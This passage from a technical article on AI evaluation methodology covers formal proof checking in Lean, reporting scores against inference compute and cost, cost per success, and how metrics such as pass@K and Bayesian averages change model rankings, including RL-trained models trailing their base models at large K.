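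Lean could select answers for only part of the release. About 45% of the papers came with Lean code, according to Xena's blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). None of the three papers that OpenAI withdrew over a sign error had Lean code. Leech and colleagues count another 14 papers that needed repairs.

Lean checks that a proof establishes the statement in the code, so a person still has to confirm that this statement matches the one in the paper. Xena gives the example of an attempt at Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that $a^n+b^n=c^n$ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when $n$ is 3 or more. Lean's natural numbers include zero, so a version written for natural numbers is false, with $a=b=c=0$ as a counterexample. Lean would reject any proof of that version. But it would accept a correct proof of a misworded statement that happened to be true and easy to prove,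 and more attempts wouldn't expose the mistake because every attempt would share it.

About 38 of the 290 results in the release with Lean code have code that doesn't state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI never claimed that it did. For example, the paper on Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, comes with a Lean proof of one of its corollaries. A reader can rely on the checker for the corollary but has to judge the main result from the written proof.

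Epoch AI avoids the mismatch in its Erdős benchmark by fixing the Lean statement before the model starts. Users must then trust the core of Lean, a judging program called Comparator, and the sandbox it runs in. Lean's core has had a bug that affected its soundness, so the false-positive rate is very low but not zero.

Formal checking also takes a lot of extra work. An OpenAI model's solution to another Erdős problem filled 18 pages, and the later Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines, mainly because the proof relied on a deep result that Lean's libraries lacked, according to Epoch AI. Anthropic's Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines. The Xena post describes running out of memory while trying to compile it and succeeding only on a borrowed machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

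## Reporting the score as a function of compute

The number of attempts is a good measure of compute only if every attempt uses about the same amount. That was roughly true when an attempt meant writing one short program. Now an attempt can range from a short answer to an agent's work over tens of millions of tokens, so two models' pass@1 scores can come from very different amounts of compute.

Some systems also draw several samples within what looks like one attempt. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the ARC-AGI puzzle benchmarks, reports that its testers had instructions to set both a number of samples and a level of reasoning effort for a preview of OpenAI's o3 model (*We tested every major AI reasoning system. There is no clear winner*, 2025).

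Instead of counting attempts, an evaluator can plot the score against inference compute, measured in tokens, money or time. Inference scaling is the rise in score along that curve. ARC Prize described an early example, OpenAI's chart for its o1 model, on which accuracy on AIME problems followed

$$s(x)\approx a+b\log_{10}x$$

Here $x$ is the compute and $b$ is the number of points gained from each tenfold increase. If $b$ is 10, going from 40% to 70% takes 1,000 times as much compute.

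### Longer attempts and more attempts

An evaluator can use a larger compute budget for one long attempt or for several separate ones. In a long attempt, the model can build on its earlier work, but it may also keep pursuing a bad approach. Separate attempts start fresh but repeat the early work. If a total budget $B$ is split equally among $K$ attempts, each gets only $B/K$.

To measure how the score rises within an attempt, the evaluator can read the intermediate results off one long run or do a separate run for each budget. METR warns in a July 2026 note on measures of ability that the two methods agree only if the agent works the same way whatever budget it expects. A person may plan differently with a week to work than with a day.

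Reading the scores at several token budgets off one run takes much less compute than doing a separate run for each. A run of 10 million tokens also contains the results at 1 million and 5 million, so the whole curve takes no more compute than the score at 10 million alone.

### Seven benchmarks at large budgets

In March 2026 the AI Security Institute reported that modest compute limits understated what models could do on hacking tasks. Its researchers then extended the work to other fields. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, tested six Anthropic and OpenAI models on five benchmarks:

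- FrontierMath, using its 12 public problems
- Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level academic questions, without the multiple-choice ones
- Terminal-Bench 2.0
- SWE-Bench Pro, a set of long software tasks
- HealthBench Hard, which grades answers in medical conversations against doctors' checklists

They added existing results from two hacking benchmarks, which brought the total to 12 models, released between April 2025 and April 2026.

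On the five main benchmarks, each model made five attempts per task without feedback and five with it. Without feedback, the software confirmed only that the answer was saved. With feedback, the software reported whether each answer was right or, on HealthBench, how many points it earned, and the attempt ended at the first fully correct answer.

Each attempt had a budget of 5 to 30 million tokens, counting everything the model read and wrote. When the model's context passed 130,000 tokens, the software replaced the earlier parts with a summary the model wrote. The model could submit up to 999 answers, but the attempt ended early if another model judged at least three answers in a row to be equivalent.

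The table shows how many percentage points the average score gained when the budget rose from the top of the usual range to the tested limit. The last column is the average gain divided by the number of tenfold increases in the budget.

| Benchmark | Usual budget | Tested limit | Gain without feedback | Gain with feedback | Average gain | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1M | 10M | 11.4 | 11.9 | 11.7 | 11.7 |
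| Humanity's Last Exam | 64K | 5M | 8.3 | 15.5 | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| Terminal-Bench | 7.3M | 10M | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16M | 30M | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench | 16K | 10M | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The FrontierMath gain is the least certain. The test used only 12 problems, so a gain of 11.7 points is about one and a half problems, and the newer models may have seen these public problems in training. The gains also varied greatly between models. McFadyen and colleagues report them as 11.7 ± 11.0 points on FrontierMath and 11.9 ± 10.4 on Humanity's Last Exam.

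Terminal-Bench scores rose only slightly because the token budget grew by only a little over a third. Per tenfold increase in budget, they were rising almost as fast as FrontierMath scores, although such a short stretch of the curve gives only a rough estimate. The starting budget of 7.3 million tokens also corresponds to the benchmark's longest time limit, 3.3 hours, while the median limit is 15 minutes. The small gain therefore doesn't show that the usual limits leave enough time for most tasks.

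Scores on HealthBench levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens. But on a set of 71 hacking tasks, all ten models tested were still improving at 50 million tokens, and three of the five models tested on The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network, were still improving at 100 million. The researchers counted a model as still improving if, at the token limit, its score was rising by at least 1 point per tenfold increase in tokens.

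A flat curve can also come from the rule for ending attempts. Without feedback, 92% to 100% of attempts on every main benchmark except Terminal-Bench ended because the model kept giving the same answer. Those models didn't use up their budgets, so raising the limit would have changed little. Another scaffold might have pushed them to try something new. McFadyen and colleagues therefore treat their results as a lower bound on what more compute can achieve.

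### Newer models gain more from large budgets

McFadyen and colleagues distinguished three ways a newer model can improve on an older one. It can solve more tasks in at least two attempts, solve them with fewer tokens, or solve them more consistently. Newer models solved more tasks on all six benchmarks, used significantly fewer tokens on four, and were more consistent on all but HealthBench.

On FrontierMath, the two oldest models' scores levelled off early, while later models' scores generally kept rising with larger compute budgets. Testing every model at the same small budget can therefore understate newer models' abilities more than older ones', which makes progress look slower than it is.

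### The curves credit any correct answer

If attempt $i$ produces a correct answer, let $\kappa_i$ be the number of tokens used when the first one appears. On a pass-or-fail benchmark, the curve from $n$ attempts is

$$S(t)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}s_i\,\mathbf{1}(\kappa_i\le t)$$

where $s_i$ is 1 if any answer in the attempt was correct and 0 otherwise, and $\mathbf{1}(\kappa_i\le t)$ is 1 once the attempt has reached that answer. This curve can never fall, even if the model later replaces a correct answer with a wrong one. It amounts to pass@K for the answers within one attempt, with K as high as 999.

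Compared with the first answer alone, extra answers raised the share of attempts with a correct answer by 6.4 percentage points on FrontierMath, 10.4 on Terminal-Bench, 14.2 on HealthBench, 14.4 on SWE-Bench Pro and 17.3 on Humanity's Last Exam, averaged over both feedback conditions. For this comparison, a HealthBench answer counted as correct if it scored above 0.38, the median.

On Humanity's Last Exam, the rise was 25.2 points with feedback and 9.3 without. Few people who ask such questions can check an answer immediately, so the lower figure is closer to ordinary use. On SWE-Bench Pro, the rise was 16.0 points with feedback and 12.7 without. A programmer with good tests could get similar feedback. Feedback made no significant difference to the success rate on the other three benchmarks.

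For attempts made without feedback, McFadyen and colleagues also tried scoring only the first or last answer, which they consider arguably closer to real use. Scores fell on most benchmarks, with the largest drop on HealthBench, where models often reached a good answer and then made it worse. They report no drop on SWE-Bench Pro and attribute this to models settling on correct answers and keeping them. That explains the result for the last answer but not the first, which scored 12.7 points below the best answer in their own figures.

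In a small pilot, a model that chose among the submitted answers recovered much of the loss on some benchmarks. Without such a selector, the published curves show only how often a model reaches a correct answer and don't measure how often a user would receive one.

### One long attempt or ten short ones

McFadyen and colleagues reused the same attempts to compare one attempt at the full budget with ten attempts at a tenth of it each. They counted a task as solved if any of the ten succeeded.

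| Benchmark | One long attempt | Ten short attempts | Total budget at which ten became better |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 62.5% | 65.3% | 9–10M tokens |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 41.7% | 60.6% | about 219K |
| Terminal-Bench | 65.7% | 72.0% | 5–10M |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67.3% | 70.1% | 23–30M |
| HealthBench | 50.1% | 78.4% | about 23K |

On the three benchmarks where the model works with tools, ten short attempts beat one long attempt only near the largest total budget, because a tenth of a smaller budget was often too little to finish the task. Three of the newest models, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, did worse on FrontierMath with ten short attempts even at the full 10 million tokens.

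Grading noise probably inflates the HealthBench gain. A small language model graded the answers, and in a checked sample it overrated about 17% by more than 0.2 on a scale of roughly 0 to 1. It underrated about as many, and McFadyen and colleagues argue that these errors cancel out. They do in an average score, but pass@10 needs only one attempt graded above the pass mark of 0.38, so each extra attempt is another chance for an overrated answer to pass. Grading noise is less of a concern for Humanity's Last Exam, where the grader accepted only one of 2,186 wrong answers in the check.

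### Reducing a curve to one number

Readers often want a single number, and the METR note describes several ways to get one from a curve. Let $s_A(x)$ be the agent's score after spending $x$, and $s_H(x)$ a person's score after spending the same amount. The inverse $s_A^{-1}(\bar s)$ is the least spending at which the agent reaches a score of $\bar s$.

Here are invented results for an agent and a person, with the score as the share of tasks solved:

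| Spending per task | Agent | Person |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | 20% | 0% |
| $10 | 40% | 0% |
| $100 | 55% | 40% |
| $1,000 | 60% | 80% |

The next table applies METR's main summaries to these results, assuming that the score changes linearly with the logarithm of spending between the listed amounts.

| Summary | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score at fixed spending of $10 | $s_A(10)$ | 40% |
| Score at a plateau | $s_A(x)$ where the gain first falls below 10 points per tenfold increase | 55% |
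| Spending needed for a fixed score of 55% | $s_A^{-1}(55\%)$ | $100 |
| Human spending that matches the agent's $10 | $s_H^{-1}(s_A(10))$ | $100 |
| Human cost divided by agent cost at 55% | $s_H^{-1}(55\%)/s_A^{-1}(55\%)$ | 2.4 |
| Highest equal spending at which the agent matches the person | $\sup\{x:s_A(x)\ge s_H(x)\}$ | $268 |
| Largest saving from using the agent | $\max_x\,[s_H^{-1}(s_A(x))-x]$ | $138 |

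The score at a fixed amount of compute is a good summary if the curve soon flattens. If the curve keeps rising, the result depends largely on the amount chosen.

Reporting the score where it plateaus avoids choosing an arbitrary compute budget, but the score may not plateau within a practical amount of compute. In the No Priors podcast interview *Why Traditional Benchmarks Fail Modern AI Models* (2026), OpenAI researcher Noam Brown says that well-scaffolded models can now work for weeks on some benchmarks before they stop improving.

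The spending needed to reach a fixed score is useful for tracking how quickly an ability gets cheaper, but it has no finite value if the agent never reaches that score.

Comparisons with people are easier to interpret, but they require measuring people's scores at several levels of spending. Some are also undefined when the agent scores higher than people at every level, because the two curves then never cross. The cost ratio can still be computed in that case, though it can depend heavily on the target score. In this example it is 2.4 at a target of 55% and 10 at a target of 40%.

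METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, also compares models with people. It is the time people typically need for tasks that a model has a 50% chance of completing. The model passes or fails each task at a fixed budget, so the measure doesn't use results at other budgets.

A user who knows what a solved task is worth can calculate the best budget directly. If each solution is worth $W$ and failures cost nothing beyond the spending itself, the net value is

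$$\max_x\,[W\,s_A(x)-x]$$

With $W$ = $500, the invented agent's net value is highest, at about $206, when spending is about $33 per task. Spending $1,000 per task would give the highest score in the table but lose $700 on average.

### Cost per success

Another way to combine score and cost is to ask how much a correct answer costs someone who keeps trying until one arrives. Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, define this for one model and one problem. If an attempt costs $C$ on average and succeeds with probability $p$, and attempts are independent, the expected number of attempts up to the first success is $1/p$. The cost per success is therefore

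$$v=\frac{C}{p}$$

If $p$ is 0, the cost is infinite, because the model will never solve the problem. To keep the average over a benchmark finite, Erol and colleagues add a human expert who almost always succeeds, and use whichever option is cheaper for each problem.

Suppose that each attempt at the four example tasks costs $0.30 and an expert charges $20 per task.

| Task | p | Model's cost per success | Cheaper option |
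|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | $0.33 | $0.33 |
| B | 0.6 | $0.50 | $0.50 |
| C | 0.2 | $1.50 | $1.50 |
| D | 0 | Infinite | $20.00 |
| **Average** | | **Infinite** | **$5.58** |

Dividing the cost of an attempt by the model's pass@1 of 42.5% would give only $0.71, which is misleading because the model can't solve task D, however many attempts one buys. Task D accounts for 90% of the combined cost, so on a benchmark like this the result depends mostly on the expert's fee and on how many tasks the model can't solve.

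On AIME 2024, combining an expert with the small Llama-3.1-8B model cost an average of $15.33 per problem, while combining an expert with o3-mini cost $2.03. These models were released by early 2025, and prices have changed since.

Erol and colleagues also found that majority voting rarely raised accuracy enough to justify its cost, which follows from the formula. A vote over five attempts costs five times as much as one attempt, so it lowers the cost per success only if it makes success more than five times as likely, which is impossible when $p$ is 0.2 or more.

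This comparison is unfair to voting, though, because the formula assumes that the user can recognise a correct answer at no cost. Someone who can do that has no need for a vote. If checking an answer costs $h$, the cost per success becomes

$$v=\frac{C+h}{p}$$

With a $5 check, the cost of solving task C rises from $1.50 to $26.50, which is more than the expert charges.

### Publishing the cost beside every score

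Even without a combined measure, an evaluator can print the cost next to the score. ARC Prize argues that every benchmark report should do this, because developers can buy extra accuracy with more compute. In its words, "Naked accuracy scores are marketing, not science." Its 2025 results on the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles show how much a score alone can hide:

| System and reasoning effort | Cost per task | Puzzles solved |
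|---|---|---|
| o3 preview, low | $200 | 75.7% |
| o3, high | $0.50 | 60.8% |
| o3-pro, high | $4.16 | 59.3% |
| o4-mini, high | $0.41 | 58.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash preview | $0.04 | 33.3% |

The o3 preview scored 15 points higher than the released o3 but cost 400 times as much per task. A buyer who saw only the scores might think the released model was simply worse.

Leaving out costs can also mislead researchers about which ideas work. *AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2024) compared three published coding agents with simple methods on HumanEval. One simple method reran GPT-4, raising the temperature slightly each time, until the program passed the example tests supplied with the problem. It was about as accurate as the best of the three agents. Two of the agents cost over 50% more than this method, and the third cost more than 50 times as much. The agents' papers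 had credited planning, reflection and debugging for gains that plain retries could match. HumanEval is easy by current standards, and Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that the more complex designs may help on harder tasks.

They recommend plotting accuracy against cost and marking the Pareto frontier, the set of systems that no other system beats on both measures. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, the same group (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) later did this for nine agent benchmarks and found the most expensive model on the frontier in only one. More reasoning effort did not raise accuracy in 21 of 36 comparisons, but these comparisons used single runs, so noise may have hidden some small gains.

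Which models are on the frontier also depends on whether compute is reported in dollars or tokens. Claude Opus 4.1 was on the frontier for one benchmark when the leaderboard used dollars, but for three when it used tokens. Dollars matter to buyers, but price changes make old results hard to compare with new ones. The price of o3, for example, fell by 80% after its release. The 2024 paper therefore recommends dollars for choosing a product and more stable measures for scientific comparisons between models. An evaluator can support both uses by publishing the token counts along with the prices and their date, so that anyone can recalculate the cost later.

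### Budgets far below the cost of a person

A score can also mislead if the token budget is too small. In joelbkr's post, METR researchers argue that many benchmarks don't give models "adequate" labor, meaning enough tokens for the score to level off or, for readers who care about cost, enough that the tokens cost as much as a person would for the same task.

One of the post's examples is WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. Its developer estimates that each would take a person a few hours, or hundreds of dollars of work, but agent runs cost at most a few dollars each. Another is PaperBench, where people had four times as long as the agents and scored about twice as high as the best one. The post predicts that newer models would do much better with larger budgets, but it doesn't test this on either benchmark.

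A larger allowance may not raise scores on its own, because agents may not use all of it. On PostTrainBench, agents have ten hours to improve a small language model, but several agents stopped after two to four hours on average. Longer runs had better results, although this may be partly because more capable agents keep working for longer.

The AI Security Institute's results support using larger budgets for FrontierMath and the hacking tasks but not for HealthBench, where more than 600 times the usual budget added almost nothing. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* reports that scores level off at some number of tokens in every release period it covers. Evaluators therefore need to justify larger budgets separately for each benchmark.

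Comparing the budget with the cost of having a person do the task also helps readers interpret rising costs. *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* points out that an agent may cost more because it is doing a larger job or because it is using more compute for the same job. Whether a $500 run is expensive depends on whether the task would take a person an hour or a month.

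### The chance of solving one famous problem

A curve can also show how the chance of solving a single problem changes with compute. OpenAI (2026) announced in May that an internal model had disproved a conjecture about the unit-distance problem, which asks how many pairs among $n$ points in a plane can be exactly 1 apart. Paul Erdős conjectured in 1946 that the maximum grows only barely faster than $n$. The model found arrangements with at least $n^{1+\delta}$ pairs for a fixed $\delta$ above zero, and the mathematician Will Sawin then showed that $\delta$ can be 0.014.

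After checking the proof, OpenAI reran its models on the problem with different amounts of compute and published their success rates. Even with the most compute, the internal model solved it only half the time, according to Understanding AI's *OpenAI's math breakthrough played to AI's strengths*.

Readers can't tell from a published proof alone whether the model was extremely lucky. A 50% success rate rules that out and implies a 94% chance of at least one proof in four independent attempts at that budget. But OpenAI measured this curve because the model had already solved the problem, one of a collection of Erdős problems it had tried, so the curve gives no information about the model's chances on the others.

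METR cautions that equal steps in probability on this curve can differ greatly in value. For a user who needs reliability, going from 95% to 100% may matter far more than going from 40% to 45%. For such cases, METR suggests the scale $-\log_{10}(1-p)$, where $p$ is the success rate. It gives 0.3 for 50%, 1 for 90% and 2 for 99%.

### Reasons to keep a fixed budget

A fixed budget makes results easier to compare, because every model works under the same limit and gets one score. Curves are harder to compare when evaluators cover different ranges, use different scaffolds or count tokens differently. A fixed budget still helps only if readers know what it is. McFadyen and colleagues checked 61 published sources for the benchmarks they studied and found no token limit in 42.

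In his 2026 ICML talk, *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, Noam Brown argues for reporting curves because a single number doesn't show how ability depends on compute. In the podcast interview, he accepts an explicit budget as an alternative. His example is GPT-5.5, which scored only a few points above GPT-5.4 on some benchmarks. GPT-5.4 had thought for much longer at maximum settings, so Brown considers the real improvement substantial. He was describing his own company's product, but the reasoning applies to any model that reaches a similar score with less compute.

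Cost is a serious objection to very large budgets. *Signal to Noise* quotes Brown's estimate that measuring what a model can do with $1 million of inference might take billions of dollars for each release. At that budget, for example, 20 attempts at each of 200 problems would cost $4 billion. Researchers also worry that if a model can work on a task for days, evaluating it can take days too (Palazzolo, *Evaluating Models is Getting Even Harder*, 2026).

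Brown suggests measuring the curve up to an affordable budget and projecting the rest, but he notes that there is little research on how well this works. A straight-line projection from the early gains in Epoch AI's repeated runs of FrontierMath would have given far too high a score.

A low limit can also keep a benchmark useful for longer. If every model solves nearly everything with a large budget, the scores no longer distinguish them. METR notes that the AI Security Institute kept a cap of 2.5 million tokens on its hacking tasks because the success rates without it were too high to calculate a time horizon. A curve keeps this information too, since it includes the score at 2.5 million tokens.

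## Whether the choice of metric changes which model comes first

Suppose that model A always solves half the tasks in a benchmark and never solves the rest, while model B has a 40% chance on every task. Which one leads depends on the metric:

| Metric | Model A | Model B | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 50% | 40% | A |
| pass@5 | 50% | 92% | B |
| pass^5 | 50% | 1% | A |
| Majority vote of 5, one possible wrong answer | 50% | 32% | A |
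| Majority vote of very many, wrong answers all different | 50% | nearly 100% | B |
| Best run of 10, benchmark of 100 tasks | 50% | about 48% | A |
| Best run of 10, benchmark of 30 tasks | 50% | about 54% | B |

B needs only two attempts per task to overtake A on pass@K, with 64% against 50%.

Two models can change places between pass@1, pass@K and pass^K only if each is higher at some positions when their success probabilities are sorted from lowest to highest. Otherwise, one model is at least as high at every position and can't trail on any of the three metrics, because all of them rise with every success probability. Here A is lower in the bottom half of the list (0 against 40%) and higher in the top half (100% against 40%). At large K, pass@K depends mostly on the bottom of the list and pass^K on the top.

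Many real comparisons don't show this pattern. The EHR-RobustGym models, for example, ranked in the same order on pass@4 and pass^4, and the three models tabulated from Microsoft's comparison kept their order under perfect selection.

### Rankings that kept changing

In *Don't Pass@k*, Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025) studied how many runs a ranking needs before it settles. According to the project page, the work began when they ranked 11 models after eight runs, added a ninth run out of curiosity, and saw the ranking change. It changed again at 16 runs, and after 80 the order on AIME 2025 still hadn't settled.

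The full study, which Hariri and colleagues published at the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, covers 20 open models, including several from the Qwen3, gpt-oss and Phi-4 families. Each model made 80 attempts at every problem in four 30-problem mathematics contests: AIME 2024, AIME 2025, HMMT 2025 and BrUMO 2025.

The researchers used the ranking by average score over all 80 runs as their reference. They then resampled the runs many times and counted how many runs it took for the ranking to match the reference and stay matched. With 11 models, ranking by average score took a mean of 27 runs on BrUMO and 44 on HMMT. The best of the pass@K rankings (K = 2, 4 or 8) took about 49 and 70. With all 20 models, the ranking did not settle within 80 runs on any contest.

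This is a strict test, because a single swap between two nearly equal models counts as a failure. In a simulation with 30 questions, two models had true averages of 60.8% and 62.1%. Their order was correct 84% of the time with 80 runs and about 95% of the time with 199 runs. A leaderboard with many models is likely to contain at least one pair this close.

### A Bayesian score that ranks models like the average

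Hariri and colleagues propose replacing both pass@K and the plain average with a Bayesian estimate. It starts from a prior, an assumption about each task's success probability before any results are in. Their default prior treats every value from 0 to 100% as equally likely, which has the same effect as adding one success and one failure to each task's record. If $c_i$ of M attempts at task $i$ succeed, the estimated success probability is

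$$m_i=\frac{c_i+1}{M+2}$$

The benchmark score $\mu$ and its standard deviation $\sigma$ are

$$\mu=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}m_i=\frac{M\bar x+1}{M+2}\qquad\qquad \sigma=\frac{1}{N}\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{m_i(1-m_i)}{M+3}}$$

where $\bar x$ is the plain average. The invented results with four tasks and five runs give 46.4% with a standard deviation of 7.4 points, close to the plain average of 45% and its fixed-task standard error of 7.9. The method also handles graded answers, by giving each grade a weight.

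The only information about the model in the formula for $\mu$ is its average score, $\bar x$. If every model has the same number of runs, the Bayesian ranking is therefore the same as the ranking by average score, and new runs change both equally often. The advantage of the Bayesian method is that it also gives an interval.

When the benchmark has enough tasks for a bell curve, a 95% credible interval runs from $\mu-1.96\sigma$ to $\mu+1.96\sigma$. Given the prior, the model's true pass@1 on these tasks has a 95% chance of lying inside it. To compare two models, the researchers calculate

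$$z=\frac{|\mu-\mu'|}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\sigma'^2}}$$

and call the order settled if $z$ is at least 1.645, which corresponds to a 95% chance that the leader really is ahead. Neighbouring models that miss this threshold share a rank. With 80 runs, the 20 models occupied only 11 distinct ranks on AIME 2025, 13 on AIME 2024, and 14 on each of the other two contests.

The prior can badly distort the score when there are few runs. A model that solves all 30 problems in a single run gets a Bayesian score of 66.7%, with an interval from 58% to 75%. This happens because the method treats the 30 success probabilities as independent, which makes the prior for their average tightly concentrated near 50%. After 80 perfect runs the score would be 98.8%, and the distortion hardly matters. Evaluators with only one or two runs would do better to publish the plain average with a suitable interval.

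### Does pass@K rank models badly?

The comparison is weaker evidence against pass@K than the paper's title suggests, because the reference ranking orders models by their average. If models A and B were in the study, pass@5 would put B first however many runs there were, and this would count as an error. But B is the better model for someone who can retry and recognise a success. The study does show that pass@K is inefficient for finding out which model has the higher average.

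In a follow-up, *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling*, Hariri, Hinczewski and colleagues (2026) applied 72 ranking methods to the same 20 models and four contests, which allows a better estimate of how much the choice of method matters. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, the share of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. If there are no ties, a τ of 0.9 means that the two rankings order 5% of pairs differently.

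With all 80 runs, the average τ between the other methods and the plain average was 0.93 to 0.95, so a typical method reversed about 3% of model pairs. Depending on the contest, 19 to 34 methods ranked the models in exactly the same order as the average. Some of this agreement is built in, because many of the methods are closely related to the average. On HMMT, the hardest contest, pass@2 had a τ of 0.937, or about six reversed pairs out of 190. The methods that differed most from the average, mainly certain voting rules and difficulty-weighted scores, reversed roughly 10% to 16% of pairs.

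Noise from a single run changed the ranking more than a typical change of method did. Ranking the models by one run's score gave a τ of about 0.76 to 0.81 against the 80-run average, equivalent to reversing roughly one pair of models in ten. Greedy decoding, which also uses a single run, gave a lower τ of between 0.64 and 0.77. On AIME 2025 and HMMT, it disagreed with the 80-run average much more than a random sampled run did, so some models must gain more than others from sampling.

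Some models' ranks also changed a lot from one contest to another. Ranked by average score over 80 runs, gpt-oss-20b at high effort came 3rd on AIME 2025 and 11th on BrUMO. But the same Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters came first in all four contests, each time clearly ahead of the runner-up.

### Trained models that fall behind their own base models

The best-known ranking reversals are between a model trained with reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) and its base model, the version before that training. In RLVR, a model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, and training makes the kinds of attempt that succeeded more likely.

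Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared base models and reinforcement-learning-trained models on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. They tested Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 8B, among others. The trained models led at K = 1, but the base models overtook them as K reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at K = 128.

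The researchers also followed one model through training. Its pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while its pass@256 fell steadily. Training had moved many success probabilities close to 100% and some to zero, which made a model like B more like A. Six reinforcement-learning algorithms had similar effects. Distillation, which trains a model on solutions written by a stronger one, instead raised the whole pass@K curve.

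Yue and colleagues conclude that current RLVR makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, without teaching it to solve new problems. They use pass@K to measure what a model could ever do and say that they are not measuring practical usefulness. A user who sends each request once should still prefer the trained model.

### Were the base models guessing?

One reply is that base models reach many correct answers through bad reasoning. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a stricter metric, CoT-Pass@K. It uses the ordinary pass@K estimator but counts an attempt as a success only if both the answer and the reasoning are correct. A language model with 8 billion parameters checked each solution's reasoning several times.

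They compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version of it trained with RLVR. The base model caught up on pass@K, as Yue and colleagues had found, but the trained model stayed ahead in CoT-Pass@K on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every K up to 1,024. Its advantage was less clear on MATH-500 and AMC 2023, where the base model soon found properly reasoned solutions too. The trained model showed no improvement on Minerva.

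Guessing is a serious concern on AIME at K = 1,024. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so random guessing has a 64% chance of getting a given problem right at least once in 1,024 attempts, compared with 12% in 128 attempts. A model's guesses are probably better than random, which would make both chances higher.

Yue and colleagues had anticipated the objection and read solutions to problems that a model solved in fewer than 5% of attempts. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one properly reasoned solution to 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model to 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, the counts were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6, leaving out one ambiguous case. They found the same crossing on programming tasks, where a guess is very unlikely to pass every unit test. Guessing therefore inflates base models' scores on some benchmarks but can't explain all the crossings.

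### Would longer training help?

Another reply came from the developers of ProRL, a small model trained for unusually long on varied problems. According to Wen and colleagues, the developers suspected that earlier experiments had covered only one subject and stopped before the model could explore properly.

*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) partly supports them. It tracked problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts, and found that a noticeable share became solvable during training. But as training continued, losses on other problems increasingly offset these gains. Some of the gains may also be luck. If the base model has a 0.1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, it has a 77% chance of failing all 256 attempts, so another 256 attempts by the same model would solve some problems of this kind.

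ProRL fell behind its base model in a later test on competition mathematics, but that test didn't cover the other subjects ProRL was trained on.

### Which crossings are real?

Both sides had mostly argued from how the curves looked. Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, instead tested whether the trained model was significantly ahead at some K and significantly behind at a larger one. The test compares the two models task by task and accounts for the fact that a pass@K curve reuses the same attempts at every K. Because of that reuse, separate error bars at each point can't establish a crossing.

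Yang first tested nine public models with limits of roughly 3,000 to 16,000 tokens per attempt. Only one showed a significant crossing, and it was no longer significant after a correction for testing many models. The four models that Yue and colleagues had also used all visibly fell behind their base models somewhere between K = 25 and K = 74, but three of these crossings were too noisy to confirm. Yang used different problems, so this doesn't overturn the 9-point gap on Minerva.

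The token limit can create or hide a change in ranking as K grows, because an attempt that runs out of tokens counts as a failure. With 8,000 tokens, one base model ran out in 31% of its attempts and its trained version, DeepScaleR, in 12%. The trained model stayed ahead at every K tested. With 32,000 tokens, those rates fell to 6% and 0.4%, and the base model overtook the trained one.

For a cleaner comparison, Yang gave four models 1,060 competition problems, with 128 attempts at each and a limit of about 32,000 tokens. The table shows each trained model's lead over its base model, in percentage points.

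| Trained model | Lead at K = 1 | Lead at K = 128 | Confirmed crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | +7.6 | −2.0 | Between K = 11 and 61 |
| ProRL-1.5B | +11.4 | −2.1 | Between K = 12 and 63 |
| AceReason-7B | +5.3 | +0.8 | None |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | +3.7 | −0.1 | None |

The two sets of tests covered 11 public trained models. Seven fell behind their base model at some K, but only two by enough to confirm a crossing after the correction. The other five reversals may be real, but the results are too noisy to confirm them. For ProRL at the 16,000-token limit, Yang estimated that a test with 1,000 problems and 256 attempts at each had only a 21% chance of detecting that the trained model ever fell behind.

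Yang also trained four versions of one small model with GRPO, a common reinforcement-learning method, and sampled them up to 4,096 times on new problems. All four fell behind the base model at around K = 200, although only one crossing was statistically confirmed. At K = 4,096 they trailed by 10 to 17 problems out of 3,000, or about half a percentage point. One of them had gained 23 points at K = 1. A version trained instead on worked solutions stayed ahead of the base model throughout.

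### How training loses some problems

The confirmed crossings come from a small group of problems. When K equals the number of attempts, the trained model's lead is the number of problems only it solved minus the number only the base model solved, divided by the total. With 128 attempts at each of the 1,060 problems, the base model solved 33 that DeepScaleR never did, and DeepScaleR solved about 12 that the base model never did. DeepScaleR therefore trails by 2.0 points, but it would lead by 1.2 without those 33 problems.

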